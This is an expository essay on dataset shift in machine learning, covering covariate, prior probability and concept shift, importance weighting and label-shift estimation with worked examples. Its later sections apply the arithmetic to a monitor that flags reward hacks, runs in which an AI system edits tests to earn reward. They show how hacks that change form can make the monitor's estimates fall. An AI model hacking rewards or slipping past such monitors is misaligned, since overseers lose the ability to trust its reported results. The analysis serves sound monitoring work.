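# Concept shift, prior shift and what the semantic–covariate split leaves out

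## Joint distributions, proxy rewards and the origin of the three-way taxonomy

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is later applied to. Textbook methods assume there is no such difference, but in practice there often is. The preface of the 2009 collection *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, opens with the stock example of spam filtering. In it, engineers spend a few years building a filter, but the spam has changed by the time they finish.

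"Changed" can mean several things. Spammers may send more of the same spam, a user may take a new job and start to receive mail on new subjects, or the mail may stay the same while readers come to see a newsletter they used to welcome as junk. The filter can fail in any of these cases, but the repair differs, and so does the chance of noticing that something is wrong. Researchers distinguish the cases by which part of a probability distribution changed and which part stayed the same.

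### One distribution, two ways to split it

X is the input the model receives, and Y is the label it has to predict. In a spam filter, X is a message and Y is either "spam" or "legitimate". The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each pair of input and label. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any case in which the joint distribution in training differs from the one in use.

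In a toy version, each message has a single feature, whether it contains the word "prize". 40% of mail is spam, and the word appears in half of all spam and 5% of legitimate mail. Of 1,000 messages, 200 are spam with the word, 200 are spam without it, 30 are legitimate with it and 570 are legitimate without it. Dividing these four counts by 1,000 gives the joint distribution.

There are two routes to the figure of 200. Starting from the labels, the probability of spam is 0.4 and the probability of "prize" given spam is 0.5, and the product is 0.2. Starting from the inputs, 230 messages in 1,000 contain the word, and of those 230 about 87% are spam; 0.23 times 0.87 is again 0.2. In general,

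P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y),

where the upright bar means "given". P(Y|X) is the probability of each label for a given input, which is what a classifier tries to estimate. P(X) is how often each input turns up, whatever its label. P(Y), the prior probability, is how common each class is, and P(X|Y) describes what the members of a class look like.

The two factorizations are mathematically equivalent, but they can describe the same change differently. Suppose spam falls from 40% of mail to 10%, while the content of spam and of legitimate messages stays the same. Only P(Y) changes in the form P(X|Y) P(Y), but both factors change in the form P(Y|X) P(X). The number of messages containing "prize" falls from 230 to 95 per 1,000, and the probability that such a message is spam falls from 0.87 to about 0.53. Any definition of a kind of shift therefore has to specify both the factor that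 changes and the factor that doesn't.

| Kind of shift | Changes | Stays the same | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | New subjects arrive; any given message would get the same verdict as before |
| Prior probability shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | Spam becomes rarer or more common but looks the same |
| Concept shift | P(Y\|X) | P(X) | The same mail arrives; readers judge some of it differently |

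### Does the input produce the label, or the label the input?

Moreno-Torres and colleagues gave these definitions a causal reading. In an X→Y problem, as they call it, the inputs determine the label. Their example is credit card fraud, where the behaviour of the card's user determines whether there is fraud. In a Y→X problem the label produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. They write the joint distribution as P(Y|X) P(X) for X→Y problems and as P(X|Y) P(Y) for Y→X problems, conditioning the effect on the cause in both cases. By their definitions, covariate shift occurs only in X→Y problems and prior probability shift only in Y→X problems. Concept shift can occur in either, when the link from cause to effect changes but the distribution of the cause stays the same. For example, a disease might produce new symptoms while the infection rate is unchanged. They describe shifts in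 which both factors change as rarer and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve".

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives a reason why causation should matter to a classification of probabilities. It assumes that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. In RNA splicing, one of its examples, the basic cellular machinery plausibly works alike across species even though their genomes differ. The conditional from effect to cause lacks this stability because it also depends on how often each cause occurs, which is why the 0.87 above changed. If a model predicts effects from causes, P(Y|X) may therefore stay the same when the inputs change, but if it predicts causes from effects, P(X|Y) is more likely to be stable.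 Handwritten digit recognition is an example of the second case, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image, even though the classifier predicts the label from the image.

The assumption that cause and mechanism are independent is easy to accept for a ribosome but harder for a spammer, who studies the filter and rewrites the mail to get past it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that such an adversary can introduce any kind of shift.

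They took the X→Y and Y→X distinction from a short polemic about ROC curves, which plot a classifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate. Advocates of ROC analysis held that the curve doesn't change when one class becomes more common. Geoffrey Webb and Kai Ming Ting objected, using the example of a golfer who plays only when free and when the weather is pleasant. Golf days become more common only if the golfer's free time or the weather changes, and then the classifier's error rates are likely to change too. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, conceded the point for X→Y problems but gave examples of Y→X problems in which the curve stays the same. In an epidemic, more people are infected but the signs of infection don't change. In a fluorescent tube factory, an ageing heating element spoils more tubes without changing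 how they are spoiled.

Fawcett and Flach class mobile phone fraud as Y→X, since whether a fraudster is using the account shapes the calls made on it. The later paper, published seven years afterwards, uses card fraud as its model case of X→Y. Phones and cards hardly differ enough to explain the reversal. The difference is in the meaning of Y, which can be either the fact that a thief has the account or a verdict determined by activity on the account.

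*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) offers a usable test of causal direction in language data, based on which variable came first and whether someone produced the other in response to it. Classifying intent is Y→X if writers state their intent before writing, and X→Y if other people annotate the finished text. Similarly, a spam label that records what the sender was doing precedes the message, while a recipient's click on "report spam" follows it. The direction depends on how people collected the labels as well as on the subject matter, which is a reason to keep the table's bare probabilities as the working definitions and add the causal account where it helps.

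### Where the terms came from

"Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable. The term "covariate shift" comes from the title of Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which studied how to reweight observations from sample surveys and designed experiments to compensate for their covariates following a different distribution from those of the whole population. In a comment printed in the 2009 book, Shimodaira recalls Shun-ichi Amari asking at a workshop in Tokyo why it was called covariate shift. Shimodaira answered that he had thought of the term for the paper's title, and took the question as a sign that its meaning wasn't clear from the name.

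That book's opening chapter, by Amos Storkey, covers simple covariate shift, prior probability shift and several other cases, including sample selection bias (a flaw in how examples enter the training set) and imbalanced data. In his closing comment in the same volume, Storkey explains why such a catalogue is useful. Without some understanding of what may have changed, any relationship between the training data and new data is possible, so the training data are no guide to the new data.

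By 2012 the terminology was inconsistent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found overlapping ideas under names such as "population drift", "fracture points" and "changes of classification", as well as one definition of covariate shift in which P(Y|X) changes, the reverse of the usual meaning. They kept Storkey's covariate shift and prior probability shift and added concept shift, which they noted was missing from the 2009 book. The phenomenon had long been called concept drift, a term Fawcett and Flach already treated as conventional in 2005, and the 2012 paper changed "drift" to "shift" only to make the names match. The paper formally defines prior probability shift as leaving P(X|Y) fixed. This is the definition to use, although the paper's closing list contradicts it by saying that P(Y|X) stays fixed.

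### Out-of-distribution detection and support

Out-of-distribution detection, a separate line of research, judges inputs one at a time. It aims to recognize inputs that do not come from the training distribution, so that the system can reject them or pass them to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and should decline to name a dish. The paper dates the term to 2017, though anomaly detection and novelty detection are closely related. A simple baseline flags an input when the classifier's highest class probability is low.

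The general definition has held steady. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies such monitors to vision-based landing, still defines the task as detecting and rejecting inputs from outside the training distribution. The names of the shifts are less settled. Researchers in this field mostly speak of covariate shift and semantic shift, the latter meaning the arrival of inputs from classes absent in training. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls this "Concept/Semantic-shift", which differs from concept shift as defined in the table above.

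Inputs can be unfamiliar to different degrees, and one boundary is the support of the training distribution, the set of inputs it can produce. If every training message was in English, a message in Finnish lies outside the support, while a flood of English advertisements may lie well inside it and only be more frequent than before. Lending is a less obvious case, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues discuss under the name of censorship. A bank learns whether an applicant will default only if it grants the loan. If a fixed scoring rule rejects everyone below some threshold, the bank has many applications from below the threshold but no outcomes, so its labelled data give no information about P(Y|X) there.

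### Rewards as labels

In reinforcement learning, the system is not given correct answers. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. Conditions can differ between training and use here too. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the reward mechanism among the things that may change, along with the starting states, the observations and the dynamics of the environment, and points out that calling a test "out-of-distribution" does not specify which of them changed.

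The true reward, written R*, is what the designer wants, but designers can seldom compute it. Nobody has a formula for a good reply to an email, for example, so someone building an assistant that drafts replies might instead use the score a person gives after reading a draft for half a minute. That score is a proxy reward, the quantity the system optimizes in place of the true one. The designer picks it because high scores and good replies tend to go together on the drafts seen so far. But a bad reply can also score well, since a fluent draft that invents a delivery date may please a rater who can't check it.

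Such a score works much like a label. Let X be the incoming email together with the draft, and let Y be the rating. These pairs have a joint distribution, as messages and spam reports do. Once raters have scored a few thousand drafts, an engineer can train a model, called a reward model, to predict Y from X. Jin and colleagues classified language tasks, not rewards, but their test applies here too. The draft exists first and the rater responds to it, so the problem is X→Y. P(Y|X) describes how raters score a given draft, and P(X) is the mix of emails and drafts they see.

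This setup differs from the spam filter in two ways. The policy writes the drafts, so P(X) changes whenever training changes the policy, even if the incoming mail stays the same. And for every draft, Y could be either the rating it received, which is the only one of the two in the data, or the value R* that the designer would give it with full information.

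## Covariate shift: the inputs move and the rule stays

Covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). Researchers in out-of-distribution detection often use the term for any change of style, such as from photographs to sketches, without checking that P(Y|X) stays the same, although the theory of covariate shift depends on that condition.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate the definition with one numerical input x and a label that is either 0 or 1. The training inputs come from two Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with variance 0.5 and centres at −2 and 2. In use, the centres move to −1 and 1. The probability of label 1 follows the same logistic function throughout,

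P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x/0.2)),

which climbs from almost 0 to almost 1 in a narrow band around zero. It equals 0.99995 at x = 2 and 0.993 at x = 1, but only 0.73 at x = 0.2.

Even a classifier that used this exact function would make more mistakes after the shift. It does best by answering 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x, but it is still wrong whenever the less likely label comes up, which happens mostly near zero. About 2% of training inputs fall between −0.6 and 0.6, compared with 27% of inputs in use. The lowest achievable error rate therefore rises from about 0.5% to about 6%. Retraining can't remove these extra errors, because the new inputs are harder to label.

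The best answer for each x stays the same, however, because it depends only on P(Y|X). In a second example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the best answer does change for some inputs. Each class has its own Gaussian, and one centre moves from 1.5 to 0.5 while the other stays at −1.5, so the ideal boundary between the classes moves too. An input of 0 used to be equally likely to come from either class, but now it more probably comes from the class centred on 0.5. P(Y|X) has changed, so this is not covariate shift by the paper's own definition.

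### When the model is too simple

In practice, a model has to learn the rule from examples. Suppose some setting of its parameters reproduces the true P(Y|X), and the training inputs vary enough to determine every parameter. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. As the training data grow, the learned rule approaches the true one, and the error caused by shifted inputs shrinks toward zero.

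A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the true rule. It is then wrong for some inputs, and ordinary fitting keeps its errors small where training inputs were dense. Takafumi Kanamori and Hidetoshi Shimodaira give an example in a chapter of the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. The true relation is the curve y = −x + x³ plus noise, and the model is a straight line. Training inputs have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, while inputs in use have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3.

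The curve falls through zero, reaches a local minimum near x = 0.58 and then rises steeply. Many training inputs lie on the rising part, so with plenty of data the ordinary least-squares line has a slope of +0.5. Nearly all inputs in use lie where the curve falls, and the best line there has a slope of −0.73. At x = −0.3 the curve's height is 0.27, but the training line predicts −0.40. Over the inputs in use, the training line's squared distance from the curve averages about 0.20, compared with 0.004 for the best line. The curve is the same in training and in use, and more training data of the same kind would only bring the fitted slope closer to +0.5.

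### Importance weighting

Kanamori and Shimodaira recover almost the right line from the training data alone by giving some examples more weight than others. To see why this works, let p(x) be the density of an input in training and q(x) its density in use. Let L(x, y) be the loss, a number for how bad the model's prediction at x is when the label is y. The aim is to minimize the average loss in use,

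Σ q(x) P(y|x) L(x, y),

summed over all inputs and labels (for a continuous x, the sum becomes an integral). Without labels from use, nobody can estimate this average directly. But multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) gives

Σ p(x) P(y|x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · L(x, y),

which is an average over the training distribution. The only change is that each loss now carries a factor w(x) = q(x)/p(x), the importance weight. An example counts double if inputs like it are twice as common in use as in training.

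Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, start instead from the ratio of the joint distribution in use to the one in training. This ratio equals w(x) times the ratio of P(Y|X) in use to P(Y|X) in training. Covariate shift assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same, so the second factor is 1. If the rule has changed, estimating the second factor requires labels for data from use.

Four noise-free points on Kanamori and Shimodaira's curve are enough to illustrate the method. Each point's weight is the ratio of the two Gaussian densities at that point.

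| x | y | Weight w(x) | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.23 | 3.63 | 72% |
| 0.25 | −0.23 | 1.33 | 26% |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.083 | 1.6% |
| 1.25 | 0.70 | 0.0009 | 0.02% |

An unweighted line fitted to these points has a slope of +0.26. The weighted line has a slope of −0.84, so it at least slopes downward where the curve does.

Weighting increases the variance of the fitted slope. Two of the four points hold 98% of the weight, so the weighted line depends almost entirely on them. If noise raises the leftmost point by 0.3, one standard deviation in the original example, the unweighted slope changes by 0.18 and the weighted slope by 0.53. If all four points have independent noise of the same size, the variance of the weighted slope is about seven times that of the unweighted one. A larger sample reduces both variances, but a few examples with very large weights can still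 dominate the weighted fit.

Kanamori and Shimodaira therefore compromise by raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 all examples count equally, and at λ = 1 the weights apply in full. They choose λ with a criterion that estimates the model's loss in use, which gave λ = 0.56 for their 100 training points.

The weights are usually unknown, but estimating them requires only unlabelled inputs from use. Feng and Tian warn against estimating p and q separately, because dividing by an uncertain density can inflate the error. One alternative is to train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from inputs in use and convert its probabilities into the ratio of the two densities. The same approach extends to reward models.

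### Is weighting worth it?

Shimodaira's 2000 paper answered this for large samples. If the model is misspecified, the density ratio is the best weight, but if the model is correct, equal weights are best. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the second half to finite samples. For a broad class of correctly specified models with a fixed number of parameters, they proved that no algorithm can beat unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The extra loss in use is of the order of

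Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

up to logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of training examples, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for training and use, which measure how much an example reveals about each parameter. If the two distributions are the same, the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) equals the number of parameters. It grows when predictions in use depend on parameters about which the training inputs reveal little.

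How much this matters in practice depends on how often models are correctly specified. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so large and flexible that they are approximately well specified. Sugiyama and Kawanabe's *Introduction and Problem Formulation* (2012), the opening chapter of a textbook on covariate shift, takes the opposite view that models are misspecified to some degree, because nobody has enough prior knowledge to get them exactly right. In the 2009 book, Sugiyama also argues that choosing a very flexible model doesn't avoid the issue. Such a model has high variance, so a practitioner will compare it with simpler ones, and a fair comparison of misspecified models needs the weights.

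In the same book, Arthur Gretton reports less encouraging practical experience with weighting. When his group had plenty of data and cross-validated carefully (testing on held-out examples), weighted and unweighted training differed fairly little, and weighting didn't always help. It helped more when they deliberately used a simpler model than they would have chosen by cross-validation, for example to make it easier to interpret. Consistent with the theory, weighting seems most useful for people who know their model is too simple but have reasons to keep it.

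### Sample selection bias

Sample selection bias can also cause covariate shift. Let s = 1 if an example enters the training set. Examples are "missing at random" if selection depends only on the input, so that s and y are independent given x. For example, suppose a bank approves loans using only the application form. Among people with identical forms, those it approves are as likely to default as those it rejects, so P(Y|X) is unchanged. The right weight is proportional to 1/P(s = 1|x). Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out that the bank can estimate this because it also keeps the rejected forms. Examples are "missing not at random" if selection also depends on the label in ways that the input doesn't capture. Suppose half the applicants with a certain form would default, and a loan officer who meets them in person approves 80% of those who would repay and 40% of those who wouldn't. Only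 a third of the approved applicants then default, and no weight based on the form can correct this. Such selection can produce covariate shift, prior probability shift, concept shift or a mixture. The economist James Heckman's correction requires a model of the selection process, with assumptions about how its errors relate to those of the outcome.

### Where training had no data

The weight q(x)/p(x) is undefined if p(x) is zero, so importance weighting requires the support of the inputs in use to lie inside the support of the training inputs. Feng and Tian describe an infinite ratio as "not fixable in general". Moreno-Torres and colleagues list a "support condition" that requires the reverse, that the training support lie inside the support in use. This is a condition for treating the training set as a biased sample of the population in use, and it doesn't make the weights finite.

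A model's predictions outside the training support may still be good. If the true relation is a straight line, a line fitted to inputs between 0 and 1 also works at 10. This is why the theorem of Ge and colleagues needs no bound on the density ratio. But labels between 0 and 1 cannot confirm that the relation stays straight near 10. Sugiyama and Kawanabe's introductory example is similar, although its weights stay finite. The inputs in use lie to the right of nearly all the training data, so weighting favours the rightmost training points. A line through those points happens to continue well because the curve stays nearly straight.

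For inputs outside the support of the training data, there is no evidence that the rule has stayed the same. Suppose the spam filter trained only on English mail starts to receive newsletters in Finnish. If its users have always regarded these as junk, this is covariate shift. If they would have welcomed them last year but have since changed their minds, the relation between message and label has changed as well. The English training data and the incoming Finnish messages are the same in both cases. Labels for the new messages would show what users think now, which is enough to repair the filter. To find out whether users had changed their minds, an engineer would also need last year's labels for Finnish mail, or would have to assume that opinions were stable.

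Shai Ben-David, another contributor to the 2009 book, calls the covariate shift assumption "practically vacuous" unless the possible labelling rules are restricted in some way. In one of his examples, a number between 0 and 1 has label 1 if its hundredth decimal digit is odd and label 0 if it is even. A model is trained only on numbers with label 1 and then used only on numbers with label 0. The labelling rule is fixed, so this is covariate shift by definition, but a model that always answers 1 would be right throughout training and wrong every time in use. A simple comparison of the inputs would not reveal the problem, because every interval contains almost exactly the same share of both sets. The example is artificial, but Ben-David's point also applies to ordinary data. When the space of possible inputs is very large, the same input seldom appears in both training and use, so almost any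 pattern of labels is compatible with a single fixed rule. The assumption is informative only when combined with another, such as that similar inputs tend to have similar labels.

### Which variables count as the input

The philosopher David Corfield, also writing in the 2009 book, connects this problem with Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is first observed before some future time t and is green, or is not observed before t and is blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colours for emeralds first seen after t. Suppose those emeralds turn out to be blue. If the input includes the time of observation, the rule "all emeralds are grue" held throughout and only the times changed, which is covariate shift beyond the support. If the input is just the stone, the relation between stone and colour has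 changed. Corfield remarks that with a broad enough notion of an input variable, all learning faces covariate shift.

Removing variables has the opposite effect. Suppose 95% of messages with the word "prize" from unknown senders are spam, but only 10% of those from known senders. These rates stay the same, but the share of "prize" messages that come from unknown senders drops from 90% in training to 40% in use. A filter that uses both the word and the sender faces covariate shift. For a filter that uses only the word, the probability that a "prize" message is spam falls from about 0.87 to 0.44, so the rule appears to have changed.

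Tasche (2022) proves in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* that, if training covers every input that occurs in use, a reduced set of features is certain to preserve covariate shift only if it keeps all the information about the label that the full set contained in training. Dropping a relevant variable or compressing the input into a few categories can therefore break the assumption behind importance weighting, even if it held for the original data. Prior probability shift survives such reductions, because if P(X|Y) stays the same, so does the distribution, within each class, of any feature computed from X.

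## Prior probability shift: the classes become more or less common

Prior probability shift changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of a pneumonia outbreak. Pneumonia causes the same symptoms as before, but someone with a cough is much more likely to have it because the disease is more common.

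The shift can also come from how researchers collect data. In a case-control study, half the subjects may have the disease, even if it is rare in the population. A classifier trained on such data will overestimate the risk for ordinary patients. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, starts from this problem and shows how to correct the classifier's outputs without refitting it.

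### Correcting the probabilities

As before, let p stand for training and q for use. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of inputs within a class in each setting:

p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y)

q(x|y) = q(y|x) q(x) / q(y).

Under prior probability shift the two left-hand sides are equal. Equating the right-hand sides and solving for q(y|x) gives

q(y|x) = p(y|x) · [q(y)/p(y)] · [p(x)/q(x)].

The last factor is the same for every class, so its value isn't needed. Multiplying each class's old probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old frequency, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, is enough.

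With two classes, the correction is quicker to calculate using odds. It multiplies the odds of a class by the same factor for every input, the new prior odds divided by the old ones. In the toy spam filter, spam fell from 40% of mail to 10%, so the prior odds fell from 2:3 to 1:9, a factor of one sixth. The odds that a message with the word "prize" was spam were 200:30, or about 6.7. Multiplying by one sixth gives odds of about 1.1, or a probability of 0.53, the same as the result from counting messages.

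Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate the shift with two Gaussian classes centred on −1.5 and 1.5. The class on the right makes up half the training data but 80% of the data in use. If both variances are 0.5, the log-odds of the right-hand class in training are 6x, so the best boundary is at zero. The correction adds ln 4, or about 1.39, which moves the boundary to x = −0.23, where 6x + 1.39 = 0. For an input at zero, the probability of the right-hand class rises from 50% to 80%.

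Moving the boundary lowers the error rate from about 1.7% to 1.3%. The old boundary misclassifies 1.7% of each class, so its error rate is 1.7% whatever the mix of classes. An unadjusted classifier therefore does no worse than it did in training, but it misses an improvement that the shift made possible. Moreno-Torres and colleagues nevertheless offer the example as a case of harm to a classifier.

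Sometimes the new class frequencies are known, but there are no labelled examples to train on. In *Shift Happens*, Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021) imagine moving a classifier of disease subtypes from one country to another. The second country has records of how common each subtype is, but its doctors never measured the markers the classifier needs. These records can't be used to train a new model, but they supply the ratios for the correction. The paper also proposes a method that doesn't assume prior probability shift. It adjusts all the predictions until their average matches the known class frequencies. Heiser and colleagues prove that this reduces the loss for any type of shift, provided the frequencies are exact and the adjustment suits the loss function.

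### A monitor for reward hacks

The same arithmetic determines how much to trust an alarm. A reward hack is a run in which an AI system earns a high proxy reward in a way its designer did not intend, for example by editing the tests its code was supposed to pass. Suppose a monitor reads the record of each run and flags suspicious ones, and that on labelled runs it flagged 90% of the hacks and 5% of the honest runs.

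If 1% of runs are hacks, then 10,000 runs include 100 hacks, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest runs, so 90 of its 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. If 20% of runs are hacks, the monitor flags 1,800 hacks and 400 honest runs, and about 82% of its flags are correct.

The monitor is the same in both cases. A team that learned to ignore its flags when hacks were rare would be ignoring mostly real hacks after the change. The opposite mistake, trusting the flags too much when hacks are rare, is probably easier to make. On a test set that is half hacks, built like a case-control study, 95% of the flags are right, but that figure is a poor guide to how the monitor will do where hacks are rare.

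### Estimating the new frequencies without labels

In use, the runs have no labels, so the hack rate is unknown. The flag rate, however, is easy to count. If π is the hack rate and f the flag rate, then

f = 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π), so π = (f − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05).

If the monitor flags 22% of runs, the estimated hack rate is 0.17/0.85, or 20%. Using the flag rate as the estimate would be nearly right here, but if the true hack rate were 1%, it would give almost 6%.

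Lipton and colleagues open with a similar puzzle. A classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia flags 0.1% of patients for months, then suddenly 5% in January. They suspect that the real January rate is even higher. If the classifier catches 60% of cases, it must also flag about 0.04% of healthy patients to flag 0.1% overall when 0.1% are ill. The formula then gives a January rate of 8.3%.

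For more than two classes, the two flag rates become a confusion matrix C. Its entry in row i and column j is the share of labelled examples that belong to class j and that the model assigns to class i. Let μ list how often the model predicts each class in use, and let w list the ratios q(y)/p(y). Under prior probability shift,

μ = C w, so w = C⁻¹ μ.

Lipton and colleagues prove that this estimate converges to the true ratios as the labelled and unlabelled samples grow, even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, because the matrix C records its mistakes. The proof assumes that P(X|Y) stays the same, that every class seen in use also occurred in training, and that C is invertible. The estimated ratios can then serve as importance weights for retraining. This requires only one weight per class, whereas correcting covariate shift requires a weight q(x)/p(x) for every possible input.

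Epidemiologists published a version of this idea in 1966, for comparing a screening test with a reference test. Lipton and colleagues learned of it after submitting their 2018 paper. Saerens and colleagues had already called the idea the standard procedure in 2002.

The monitor's matrix is invertible if the monitor flags hacks and honest runs at different rates. The closer those rates are, the less precise the estimated hack rate is. Consider a poor monitor that flags 30% of hacks and 20% of honest runs. At a hack rate of 20% it also flags 22% of runs, and the formula again recovers the right answer. But in a sample of 1,000 runs, the flag rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The formula divides this error by the difference between the two rates, so the uncertainty about the hack rate is about 1.5 points when the difference is 0.85 and 13 points when it is 0.10.

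In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) encountered this problem in experiments on Amazon reviews. They trained classifiers on 5,000 reviews to tell positive from negative ones, then estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. When this share differed by about 50 percentage points between training and use, counting the predictions gave an average error of 17 points, and the corrected count gave an average error of 9. The corrected count's occasional very large errors came from training sets in which one class made up only 2% of the examples, which made the estimated rates unreliable. In 46 of the 100 worst cases, the correction's denominator was below 0.05.

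### Expectation-maximization

A method that Saerens and colleagues introduced did better, with an average error below 3 points for the same size of shift. It uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions. It starts by assuming that the class frequencies are the same as in training, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Correct the probabilities for every new input with Bayes' rule, using the current estimate of the class frequencies.
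2. Average the corrected probabilities over all the new inputs, and take the result as the new estimate.

This is an instance of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, a general method for fitting models with unobserved variables (here, the missing labels). Each round raises the probability of the new inputs under the estimated class frequencies, until that probability reaches a maximum.

Suppose the monitor's probabilities come from a period when 1% of runs were hacks, so that a flagged run has a 15.4% chance of being a hack and an unflagged one a 0.1% chance. Now it flags 22% of runs. Averaging the old probabilities over the new runs gives a hack rate of 3.5%. With 3.5% as the prior, a flagged run has a 39% chance of being a hack, and the average rises to 8.9%. Repeating the update gives 14.8%, 18.1%, 19.3% and 19.8%, and the estimates converge to 20%.

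With only two possible outputs, EM thus gives the same estimate as the confusion matrix. Graded scores give EM more information, because a run that scores 0.99 is stronger evidence than one that barely crosses the threshold. Saerens and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data, using a neural network trained on equal numbers from two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion matrix 18.1%. Correcting the network's outputs with the EM estimate raised its accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% possible with the true frequencies. On a real diabetes dataset, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3%. The confusion matrix led to nearly the same accuracy in most tests, even where its estimates were worse, so a rough estimate of the frequencies may be enough for classification.

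EM's weakness is that it relies on the classifier's probabilities being correct. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes it as maximum likelihood estimation with the classifier's outputs substituted for the true P(Y|X). If the monitor reported a 30% chance of a hack for flagged runs when the true chance was 15.4%, EM would estimate about 23% instead of 20%. The confusion matrix would still give 20%, because it depends on how often the monitor flags runs, not on the probabilities it reports.

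Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) explain in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that EM is guaranteed to find the true class frequencies only if the classifier is completely calibrated, meaning that its probability for every class is correct. Most classifiers, including deep neural networks, are not, and are often overconfident. In earlier comparisons, EM still consistently beat the confusion matrix method, but only after researchers recalibrated the classifier's outputs. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the classifier has to be reasonably accurate, a condition that Saerens and colleagues stated but later papers rarely mention.

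Their own method needs only the most probable class after correction to be right, not the probabilities themselves. It counts the classes among the most confident predictions and uses these counts as a first estimate of the class frequencies. It then goes through the remaining inputs from most to least confident, correcting each prediction with Bayes' rule and adding the most probable class to the count. The method consistently outperformed EM on two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects and animals. Those tests varied the class frequencies and the calibration but kept P(X|Y) fixed.

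### When the hacks begin to look different

All of these estimates assume that P(X|Y) hasn't changed. For the monitor, this means it still catches 90% of hacks and flags 5% of honest runs. Suppose the hack rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but the system also finds new ways to hack that the monitor catches less often, and the monitor's overall catch rate falls to 47.5%. The monitor now flags 19% of all runs correctly and 3% wrongly. The flag rate is still 22%, so the estimated hack rate is still 20%.

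If the catch rate fell to 5%, the monitor would flag hacks as often as honest runs, and the estimate would be zero even if every run were a hack. The estimate can also be too high. If a new kind of task makes honest runs look odd and the monitor flags 10% of them, a true hack rate of 1% produces an estimate of nearly 7%.

P(X|Y) can change even if no new kind of hack appears. González and colleagues describe ecologists who use photographs of water samples to estimate how common different groups of plankton are. Each group contains several species, and when one species multiplies, the group as a whole looks different even though no species has changed. The same may happen with reward hacks. Suppose there are two kinds, and the monitor catches 98% of one and 58% of the other. If the first kind makes up 80% of hacks, the overall catch rate is 90%. If its share falls to 20%, the catch rate falls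 to 66%, and a true hack rate of 20% yields an estimate of about 14%.

Treating the two kinds of hack as separate classes would turn this back into ordinary prior probability shift. But a single flag can't provide estimates for three classes, so the monitor would need at least three distinct outputs. The classes' input distributions must also be linearly independent, a condition Lecestre (2025) sets in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*. If one kind of hack had the same input distribution as a mixture of honest runs and the other kind, many combinations of class frequencies would fit the unlabelled data equally well.

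Lipton and colleagues suggest testing the assumption by checking whether the training inputs, weighted by the estimated ratios, have the same distribution as the inputs in use. The test is useless with a single flag, because some hack rate between 0 and 1 will match any flag rate between 5% and 90%. With richer records, it could detect hacks that look unlike anything in the training data. It would still miss new hacks that look exactly like honest runs, because a lower hack rate explains those inputs equally well.

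González and colleagues found that many methods that cope with prior probability shift do not necessarily cope with other types of shift, and that none was robust to every type they simulated. They add that it is difficult in practice to verify that P(X|Y) has not changed.

### A common misstatement

Definition 3 of Moreno-Torres and colleagues holds P(X|Y) fixed, but their closing list mistakenly holds P(Y|X) fixed instead. The same slip appears in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025), which defines label shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed.

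If P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed, the Bayes correction multiplies the odds of some classes by a factor other than 1, so P(Y|X) changes for inputs that could belong to more than one class. In the two-class Gaussian example, P(Y|X) changes for every input, which is why the best boundary moves.

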